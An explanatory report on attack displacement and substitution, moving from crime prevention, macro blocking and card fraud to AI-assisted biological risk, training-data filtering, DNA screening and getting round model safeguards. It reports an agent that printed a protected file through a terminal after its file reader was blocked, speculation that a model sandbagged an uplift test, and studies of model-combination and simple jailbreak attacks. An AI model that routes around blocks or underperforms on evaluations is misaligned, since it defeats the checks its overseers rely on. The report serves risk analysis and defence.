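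The timing of these changes is good evidence of substitution, but the study compares totals and doesn't follow particular groups. Political events in the same years could also have increased kidnappings. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada concludes that metal detectors reduced hijackings, but only that there "may" have been substitution. It found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. The American government's CrimeSolutions site rates airport screening as "Promising" for reducing hijackings, a narrower claim than reducing terrorism.

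### Burglars and thieves often give up

Ordinary crime is much more common than terrorism, so researchers can compare many more cases. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crimes harder or less rewarding to commit, for example with better locks or lighting. They looked for displacement and for its opposite, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls among people or places the project didn't protect. Diffusion can happen because offenders don't know exactly where the new measures end, or because they decide the whole area is no longer worth the effort.

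The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by what offenders might have changed. Many evaluations checked for several kinds of change.

| What offenders might change | Number of checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
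| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

In the 300 checks for changes other than movement to another place, displacement appeared 28% of the time and diffusion only 17%. Criminologists often cite the bottom row as evidence that displacement is no more common than diffusion, but that result depends on the checks for movement to another place, which make up nearly half the total. Changes of method and target are the most relevant to someone defending an AI agent, and researchers have studied them much less than movement to another place.

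The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, large or small, not the share of prevented crimes that came back. Guerette and Bowers had suitable data on the size of the effect from only 13 studies. In these, when crime moved to nearby places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Bowers and colleagues (2011) found that police operations focused on particular places generally reduced crime, and that benefits spread to surrounding areas at least as often as crime did. Braga and colleagues (2012) found a small but statistically significant spread of benefits from policing crime hot spots. These two reviews share some studies, so they are not fully independent. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) concludes that offenders giving up and benefits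 spreading often outweigh displacement.

Interviews suggest why so many offenders don't switch. When Bennett and Wright asked burglars in the 1980s what they did if something prevented a burglary, only 43% said they would look for another opportunity. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day.

Researchers mostly look for displacement close to the protected area and soon after the change. They can miss an offender who moves to another city or takes up internet fraud, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing acknowledges. So the evidence is strong that a burglar won't simply move to the next street, but weaker that total crime falls by as much as the local figures suggest.

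### Microsoft's block on macros

Email criminals changed their methods much faster. For years they sent Office documents with macros (small programs inside the document) that installed malware once the recipient agreed to run them. In October 2021 Microsoft announced that it would block one kind of macro by default, and in February 2022 it announced the same for another kind. It began introducing the changes during 2022.

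The security firm Proofpoint tracked the attackers' response in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*. Between October 2021 and June 2022, the use of macros in the email campaigns it analysed fell by about 66%, while campaigns using container files (which bundle other files) or Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. Many attackers seem to have switched methods before the block had fully taken effect.

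Some attackers bypassed the macro block. Windows marks files that come from the internet, and Office uses the mark to decide whether to block a macro. A downloaded container file has the mark, but the document inside it might not, so its macro could still run if the recipient agreed. Other attackers used substitution, putting a shortcut or program in the container that could install malware without a macro. Fixing the missing mark would stop the bypass but do little about the substitution.

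The two percentages don't show whether the total number of attacks fell, because they start from different numbers of campaigns. If there were 100 macro campaigns and 20 campaigns using the other files at first, the total would have fallen from 120 to 89. If there were 60 using the other files, it would have risen from 160 to 199. A few large gangs can also change the figures considerably. For example, one of the two kinds of macro became more common again in March 2022, probably because the gang behind the Emotet malware sent more campaigns.

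The drop in macro use lasted. Proofpoint had counted almost 700 campaigns using one kind of macro in 2021 and nearly as many using the other, but by 2023 macros barely appeared in its data, Cybersecurity Dive reported. No single method replaced them. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* reports that attackers experiment constantly, and that when one group tries a new technique, others copy it within weeks or months. Only some of the more sophisticated groups have the time and money to develop and test techniques, but the others can switch with less of both by waiting to copy them.

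By the second quarter of 2026, malware made up only 4–6% of the malicious attachments and links that Microsoft detected in email, and nearly all the rest were designed to steal passwords. Blocking macros may have contributed to malware's low share, but Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes it as part of a long-term decline. Attackers have also found methods that don't need attachments, such as ClickFix, in which they persuade people to run a harmful command themselves, supposedly to fix a problem. ClickFix has become the most common way attackers get into systems, according to SC Media's summary of Microsoft's 2025 figures.

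### A phishing service that its customers did not replace

Cybercriminals don't always recover so well. In March 2026, Microsoft, working with Europol, seized 330 domains belonging to Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out tools for stealing login details. Phishing messages linked to the service fell 92%, from an average of 15.1 million a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026. Microsoft found that Tycoon2FA's customers had not moved to replacement services on a comparable scale.

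Many Tycoon2FA pages had hidden behind a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, which made the pages harder for security tools to inspect. As Tycoon2FA's activity fell, total CAPTCHA phishing also fell, from nearly 12 million attacks in March to 2.2 million in June. If Tycoon2FA's share of CAPTCHA sites is a fair guide to its share of attacks, other groups' CAPTCHA attacks fell from roughly 7 million to 2 million. They should have risen if customers had simply taken this method to other services.

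This is good evidence against displacement to similar services, but not against displacement to other kinds of phishing. Microsoft detected 2.4 billion phishing emails in June, so Tycoon2FA's former customers could have sent 14 million of them without visibly affecting the total. Fraudulent calls through Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and calling program, had also reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. But much of that increase came before the seizure, so displacement from Tycoon2FA can't explain all of it.

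Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) says the service probably became popular because of earlier action against two of its competitors, Caffeine and RaccoonO365. Their customers could move to Tycoon2FA, but by June 2026 no service of comparable size had replaced Tycoon2FA itself. Someone may still build one, since three months is too short a time to be sure.

### Chip cards and online fraud

Bank cards have a longer record. Criminals forged older cards by copying the data on the magnetic stripe. A chip generates a new code for each payment, so a copy of an old code is useless. But anyone who knows the card's number may still be able to use it online, where the shop doesn't read the chip.

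Britain began introducing chip cards with PINs in 2004. Forgery rose at first because banks had left the magnetic stripe on the cards and customers now typed their PINs in shops, where criminals could copy the stripe, record the PIN and withdraw cash with a forged card. Counterfeit fraud took five years to return to its earlier level (Anderson and Murdoch, *EMV*, 2014). American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections* reported that card fraud inside the country had fallen sharply, but remote fraud, mostly online, had grown by 37% in a year and total losses had passed their 2004 peak.

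Over a longer period, chips greatly reduced forgery. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) reports that British losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. Losses from remote purchases hardly changed, going from £432.3 million to £423.5 million, so criminals who gave up forgery in that decade did not cause a net rise in remote losses. But the number of remote cases more than doubled, to 3.2 million, while the average loss fell from £300 to £132, so criminals were using many more cards to steal about the same total.

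The growth of online shopping makes the earlier increase hard to interpret. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) reports that total British card fraud rose by 55% between 2010 and 2017 but fell slightly as a share of spending, from £7.40 to £7.00 per £10,000. People were spending more on their cards, so fraud could have risen even if no criminals had changed methods.

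Rates are therefore more informative than totals. In October 2015, US shops without chip readers became liable for some fraud. Between 2015 and 2016, in-person fraud fell from $12.20 to $9.30 per $10,000, while remote fraud rose from $15.50 to $18.70. More online shopping alone wouldn't raise the remote rate, so these figures are better evidence of displacement than the totals are. But they cover only one year, and remote fraud seems to have started rising before chip cards became common. American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong* reports that shops and card networks disagree about whether the chips caused the shift.

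American debit cards also show what can happen when an old method of attack still works. Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City compared payment networks that traditionally ask for a PIN with those that traditionally relied on a signature, such as Visa and Mastercard. Between 2015 and 2021, the counterfeit rate fell from $3.20 to $1.70 per $10,000 on the PIN networks, but went from $9.00 to $9.10 on the signature networks. A criminal can damage the chip on a forged card so that the shop's terminal reads the magnetic stripe instead, and Hayashi thinks theft of stripe data may partly explain the lack of progress on the signature networks. In Australia and France, the counterfeit rate was about $0.10 per $10,000.

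European banks have since made online payments harder to fake by requiring strong customer authentication, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. This works well for cards, according to a joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025). Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require these checks. Criminals increasingly target exempt payments or persuade customers to approve fraudulent ones.

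British criminals have moved in a similar direction. Losses from scams in which people send the money themselves rose from £420.7 million in 2020 to £576.4 million in 2025, while losses from payments the customer didn't authorise fell from £783.8 million to £703.4 million. Warnings that the name on an account doesn't match can stop someone who means to pay a solicitor from paying a thief, but they do much less for someone who knows whom they are paying and wrongly believes the investment is real. Scams in which the victim meant to pay someone else fell from over half of the losses on money people sent themselves in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. However, some victims take years to discover an investment scam, so part of the recent increase may reflect older crimes.

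### What makes switching more likely

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists three main influences on displacement: how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and whether other opportunities are nearby. These fit the model fairly well. Motivation affects how bad doing nothing would be for the offender, and familiarity affects how hard it is to switch. A casual shoplifter who finds the local supermarket too well protected probably won't travel to another town to steal a chocolate bar, but someone who steals to pay for an addiction has a stronger reason to keep going.

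Attackers can switch methods more easily when the new method uses skills and resources they already have. A criminal with a stolen card number can use it online without learning to forge anything. The groups that sent malicious documents already had mailing lists, malware and ways to make money from infected computers, so they only had to replace the attachment. In Sweden, tighter identity checks reduced cheque fraud, with no sign that offenders switched to a range of other crimes. Presumably some of them had no other criminal skill that paid as well.

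Attackers can buy skills they lack. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) describes phishing as an assembly line in which separate services supply message templates, infrastructure, email distribution, and ways to make money. A customer can replace one supplier and keep the rest. But if many customers depend on the same supplier, removing it can disrupt all of them at once, as the action against Tycoon2FA apparently did.

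An alternative method also has to serve the attacker's goal. A hijacker who wants a government to free prisoners can seize a building full of hostages instead, but one who wants a free flight to another country can't get one that way. Metal detectors could therefore stop the second hijacker completely but only redirect the first.

### Rare catastrophes and AI agents

All of these cases are natural experiments, in which researchers study a change that somebody made for another purpose. They can't observe what would have happened without the change, so they have trouble separating its effects from those of the growth of online shopping. They also can't tell from totals whether existing criminals switched methods or new ones started with the second method. This matters to defenders because the difficulty of switching delays criminals who have already invested in the old method, but not newcomers.

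Researchers can measure a 30% return rate among thousands of burglaries, but not among catastrophic attacks, which happen once in several decades. The attackers also differ from most burglars. People who plan mass murder for an ideological cause are probably highly committed, which makes them more likely to switch methods, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did when it turned from biological weapons to chemical ones. But they may also need rare skills that are useful for only one method, which would make switching harder. The 26% figure from crime prevention is very little help in judging which influence is stronger.

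The harm done by an attacker's second choice of weapon may matter more than the chance of switching. Suppose a group would kill 100,000 people with one weapon, but if blocked, it is certain to switch to another and kill 100. Displacement is 100%, but the block still prevents 99.9% of the deaths. Blocking a catastrophic weapon can therefore prevent most of the harm even if no attacker gives up, provided that the remaining options are much less destructive.

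AI agents, by contrast, are likely to switch methods more readily than burglars, because they can try another method quickly, without travelling to an unfamiliar neighbourhood or risking arrest. When Google Antigravity's agent was blocked from opening a protected file with its normal file reader, it immediately printed the file with a terminal command. Suppose each alternative has an independent 5% chance of working. A burglar who makes two attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, while an agent that makes 20 has about a 64% chance. When one agent finds a method that works, others may be able to use it immediately, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

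People who attack with the help of AI may also find it easier to switch methods, since AI can supply some of the skills a new method requires and they may be able to switch between AI models. This weakens one of the main reasons displacement has been limited in ordinary crime. But AI agents have no inherent need to succeed, and developers can train them to stop and report when they are blocked instead of looking for a way around. This would make an agent more likely to do nothing, even if its alternatives stayed the same. We can't tell from the crime figures how reliably such training would work.

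## Biological weapons: which steps hold an attacker back

In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons. It had money, members with scientific training, and years in which the police largely left it alone. It released biological agents several times, including in Tokyo in 1993, but is not known to have killed anyone with them. The cult also made the nerve agent sarin and used it to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The subway attack also injured thousands.

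Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of intent and resources, but something still stopped its biological attacks from working. The cult killed people with sarin instead. This only partly fits the pattern of substitution, because the cult kept trying biological attacks after it had started making sarin. A working biological weapon might have killed far more people, so the failure may still have saved many lives. It's unclear from this case how much of the difficulty came from a lack of practical skill and how much from mistakes that an expert adviser would have caught. That distinction matters for judging the risk from AI, which can give advice but can't yet do most of the work.

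### Attempts, success and harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the points at which AI developers consider a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. For deliberate misuse, they calculate risk as:

Risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from a success, measured in casualties for biological attacks. P is the product of the conditional probabilities of completing each stage of an attack. The model has six stages, but in broad terms an attacker has to plan the attack, acquire materials, produce the weapon and deliver it. Planning mostly takes information. The later stages depend more on physical materials and on tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained through laboratory work.

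Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of planning well, then a 10% chance of acquiring the materials, 5% of producing the weapon and 10% of delivering it. The chance of success is 1 in 4,000. An AI adviser that makes the planning perfect raises this to 1 in 2,000, and further help with planning cannot raise it beyond that. So a large improvement in information may change little while the physical stages stay hard.

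The argument works only if planning was fairly easy without AI. If the attacker had only a 5% chance of planning well, perfect planning would raise the chance of success twentyfold, from 1 in 40,000 to the same 1 in 2,000. AI could also increase N by making the project look feasible to people who would otherwise never have tried.

Acquisition and delivery may also be easier than a simple chain suggests, because an attacker can do each by more than one route. An analyst who uses the probability of success by one route as the probability for the whole stage will therefore underestimate the risk. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how interchangeable the routes are, and that the answer probably depends on the attacker.

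Anterola and colleagues don't estimate the biological risk, and they conclude that they can't yet set a numerical limit for biology as they do for cyberattacks. Researchers who estimate cybercrime can compare their figures with thousands of real incidents, but there have been practically no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody can check P or H against experience.

Existing tests don't help much, because they mostly measure planning and parts of laboratory design. AI models already score near the maximum on the planning tests, and there is no agreed way to measure how much AI helps with the last part of production or with delivery. In Anthropic's trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory plans as people without it, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus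 4.5. These differences could be noise, because the trials were small and had no published margins of error. Opus 4.6 might also have recognised the test and deliberately given less help.

### When several steps become easier

A tool that makes one step easier may be less worrying than one that makes four steps easier. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. ESM3 is an AI model that designs proteins, and anyone can download a small version of it.

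Qureshi and colleagues present this as a reply to Peppin and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that current biological AI tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. They read Peppin's team as concerned only about a tool that could change the outcome by itself. In response, they cite a 2020 analysis by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, which assumes that attackers' capabilities follow a power law, with many weak actors and very few powerful ones. Making several steps easier then in effect shortens the chain of steps, which matters most for the weak actors.

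A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of success at every step, and 10 strong actors each have a 50% chance. If all of them attempted seven steps, the expected number of successes would be 0.001 among the weak actors and 0.08 among the strong ones. If a tool guaranteed success at four of the steps, the expected numbers would rise to 10 and 1.25. The total would increase more than a hundredfold, and most of the danger would come from the weak actors, who previously posed almost none.

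No existing tool makes four steps certain, and Qureshi and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective. If the tool instead doubled the weak actors' chances at those four steps, from 10% to 20%, their expected successes would rise 16-fold, but only to 0.016. The developers of ESM3 also removed many viral proteins from the training data of the downloadable version. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made it substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. ESM3 is therefore weak evidence that the chain has already become much shorter, but the same math applies to any tool that helps at several steps.

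Laboratory automation could be such a tool. Anterola and colleagues think it may turn physical problems into informational ones, which AI can help with. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and coordinate the equipment. People still had to build and configure the laboratory, prepare and replenish its supplies, and deal with some equipment failures. It has only worked with DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals, and its developers did not test whether novices could use it for dangerous work. Physical barriers still seem to hold attackers back, but Anterola and colleagues recommend monitoring them and treating them as temporary.

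### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

AI has looked very capable on knowledge tests for some time. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). AI can also help beginners with work on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity.

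Laboratory trials are much rarer, and the early ones were tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one from 2025 with eight participants, which found no evidence that AI helped. It also lists one with ten participants, in which the AI group did somewhat better, but ten were too few to be sure that AI helped.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran by far the largest of these trials, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone and were trained only in safety. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet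 and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 used the internet without AI. The tasks simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further before failing. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through.

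Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial couldn't reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in the internet group succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't have a tenfold effect, but they could have had a smaller one.

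The study also tested only some of the steps an attacker would need to complete. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. They warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate for newer models.

A reanalysis suggests that the newer models could do better. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the core tasks, assembling pieces of DNA. In the AI group, 56 people had asked for the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, and 12 finished the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41% (12 out of 29). The original analysis had counted all 56, which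 gave a rate of 21% and made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

Bad advice from AI therefore accounted for some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had made workable choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who made good choices may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three tasks participants had to complete.

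The reanalysis makes the division between informational and physical stages less clear. Assembling DNA is laboratory work, but many novices failed at a decision they could have made at a desk. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience. This argument is based on the laboratory experience of SecureBio's scientists, so it is informed opinion and not a measurement. The best way to settle the matter would be to repeat the trial with current models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect.

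### Filtering dangerous biology out of training data

If attackers need knowledge that they lack, a developer can try to keep that knowledge out of its model. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, and anyone who can download the model can usually undo that training with little effort. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the data before training.

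Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They tested the models' knowledge with questions about harmless topics closely related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on these questions than one trained on unfiltered data, but about as well on general knowledge.

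The lack of knowledge was also fairly durable. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps, and the filtered models still resisted relearning much better than models with other safeguards. Earlier methods had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

But the filtered models still did well on the same kind of question when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. This is a bypass, because the attack still needs the knowledge but the model no longer has to supply it from memory. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without AI, so the model may add little. It could still help someone who has the passage but doesn't understand it.

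Another technique, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It stopped models from using the supplied passages but was much easier to undo by retraining. The two methods work well together against many attacks, but none of the defences, alone or combined, stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

The resistance to retraining also looks weaker when measured in money. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that one of O'Brien's retraining runs would cost about $50 for someone who already had suitable data and the skill to use it. They also tested filtering on protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected other tasks, and this gap grew with model size. But retraining on the missing proteins restored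 the lost performance for at most about $80. A single family of viruses also accounted for more than three quarters of the largest model's loss on the basic prediction task, so the average overstates how broad the protection was.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, both filtered out unwanted knowledge and suppressed it during training. For a model with 1 billion parameters, recovering the knowledge took more than 20 times as much retraining text as after filtering alone. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in, so the method may work less well for the knowledge that developers most want to suppress. If undoing a safeguard costs $50, a 20-fold increase raises the cost to only $1,000.

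Filtering therefore weakens a condition without removing it. It can still be worthwhile, particularly as filtering took less than 1% of the computing power O'Brien and colleagues used for training. A novice who needs AI to explain basic biology probably can't retrain a model either. But one capable person could retrain a model and share it with many novices, and the filter would then protect only against people who didn't know where to find the copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

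### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Other safeguards work at the acquisition stage. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies that make it. In synthesis screening, the company checks who the customer is and whether the sequence could be dangerous. These checks don't depend on which AI model, if any, the customer consulted.

American rules on nucleic acid screening have changed several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them back to voluntary guidance in 2010. A framework released in April 2024 made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research, but an executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

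The replacement came on 5 November 2026. Citing coverage in *Science*, 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. The government will phase in the rules over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

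The policy applies only to federally funded researchers in the United States, so it doesn't directly cover a private buyer. It covers new benchtop machines but not those already in use, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks an attacker could exploit its exemptions for some orders. Endy also doubts that the agency responsible will have enough money to enforce it. Esvelt still welcomes the policy because it will make misuse harder and may encourage companies to screen all their customers.

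Congress could extend the DNA screening rules beyond federal grantees to everyone, and draft legislation already exists, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening efforts. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies will want access to the American market.

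Full screening coverage is still some way off. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 goals for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even then, some suppliers would miss a dangerous order, so it also wants to keep attackers from finding out which ones.

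Perfect screening would stop attackers from getting dangerous DNA from commercial suppliers, but Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that people can make dangerous pathogens without synthesising DNA from scratch. Gronvall supports screening as one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. In the formula, vaccines and preparedness reduce H, the harm from a successful attack. They would help however the attacker had made the pathogen, and also in a natural pandemic.

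### Forecasts of the risk

There have been so few past attacks that researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, under various assumptions about AI.

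*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 forecasters, taken before and after they learned the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues. The survey also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage.

| Who gave the estimate | Assumption | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2025 survey | None | 0.3% |
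| Experts, 2025 survey | AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| Experts, 2025 survey | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| Experts, 2025 survey | The same, with two sets of safeguards | 0.4% |
| Later survey, before the trial results | None | 0.3% |
| Later survey, after the trial results | None | 0.2% |
| Later survey, after the trial results | A new trial finds that 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

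One set of safeguards would prevent people from downloading the most advanced models and protect those models against jailbreaks. The other would require DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The median expert expected the two together to undo about nine tenths of the increase in risk from AI, which makes sense if attackers would need both the model's help and a supplier's DNA. But the estimate assumes that no equally capable model is available to download.

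Nobody can check these figures, and the forecasters have misjudged related questions that could be checked. Most participants in the 2025 survey expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but o3 had already done so by April 2025. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet the later survey, with different participants, began at 0.3% again. Those participants' median forecast for the laboratory trial was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. The virologists among them had predicted 40%, and the superforecasters 16%.

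Learning this lowered the median estimate only slightly, and 30 of the 65 people who answered again didn't change theirs. If a future trial showed that AI raised novices' success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.3% to 0.7%. If the success rate rose tenfold, to 50%, the estimate would be 1.3%.

If every attacker were a novice, a fivefold increase at one stage would raise the risk fivefold. The forecasts fit better if only about a third of the original 0.3% depends on novices. A fivefold increase in that third gives a total risk of 0.7%, and a tenfold increase gives 1.2%. The rest could come from trained scientists, states and laboratory accidents, all of which the survey's definition includes. A safeguard that stopped every novice would do little to reduce the risk from those sources.

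## Safeguards on one AI model when others are available

The experts who expected safeguards to undo most of the added biological risk from AI assumed that attackers could not download an equally capable model. Many arguments about misuse rely on a similar assumption. An attacker needs AI help that is both capable and willing. A developer whose capable model reliably refuses blocks the attack only if no other model can do the job and a single model has to supply both the ability and the willingness.

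### Combining models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that ability and willingness can come from different models. The study combined Claude 3 Opus, one of the most capable models of the time, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model that anyone could download. Together they produced working code with a deliberate security flaw in 43% of cases. Neither managed more than about 3% alone, because Claude nearly always refused and Llama usually wasn't capable enough.

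Claude never produced anything harmful in these tests, so training it to refuse harmful requests more reliably would not have helped. How much Claude helped depended on the weaker model. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help, while a smaller Llama model reached only 4% with help. Another AI model, GPT-4, judged the results, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large difference between 3% and 43%.

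Attackers now have less need to combine models, because some capable downloadable models also comply with harmful requests. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai delayed the public release of the next version, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) still got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

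Fasano's team works for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which sells no models, also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### How far behind the substitutes are

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Researchers usually use time to measure how far these models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open model's score on a general index and finds the first publicly available closed model that matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better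 open model.

Other groups have measured the lag in cybersecurity, where the substitutes matter most for current misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking exercises and simulated attacks on whole networks. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI.

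| Source, 2026 | Open model | What it measures | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | General ability | 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
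| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

The estimated lag between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. All these figures compare open models with closed ones that the public can use, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

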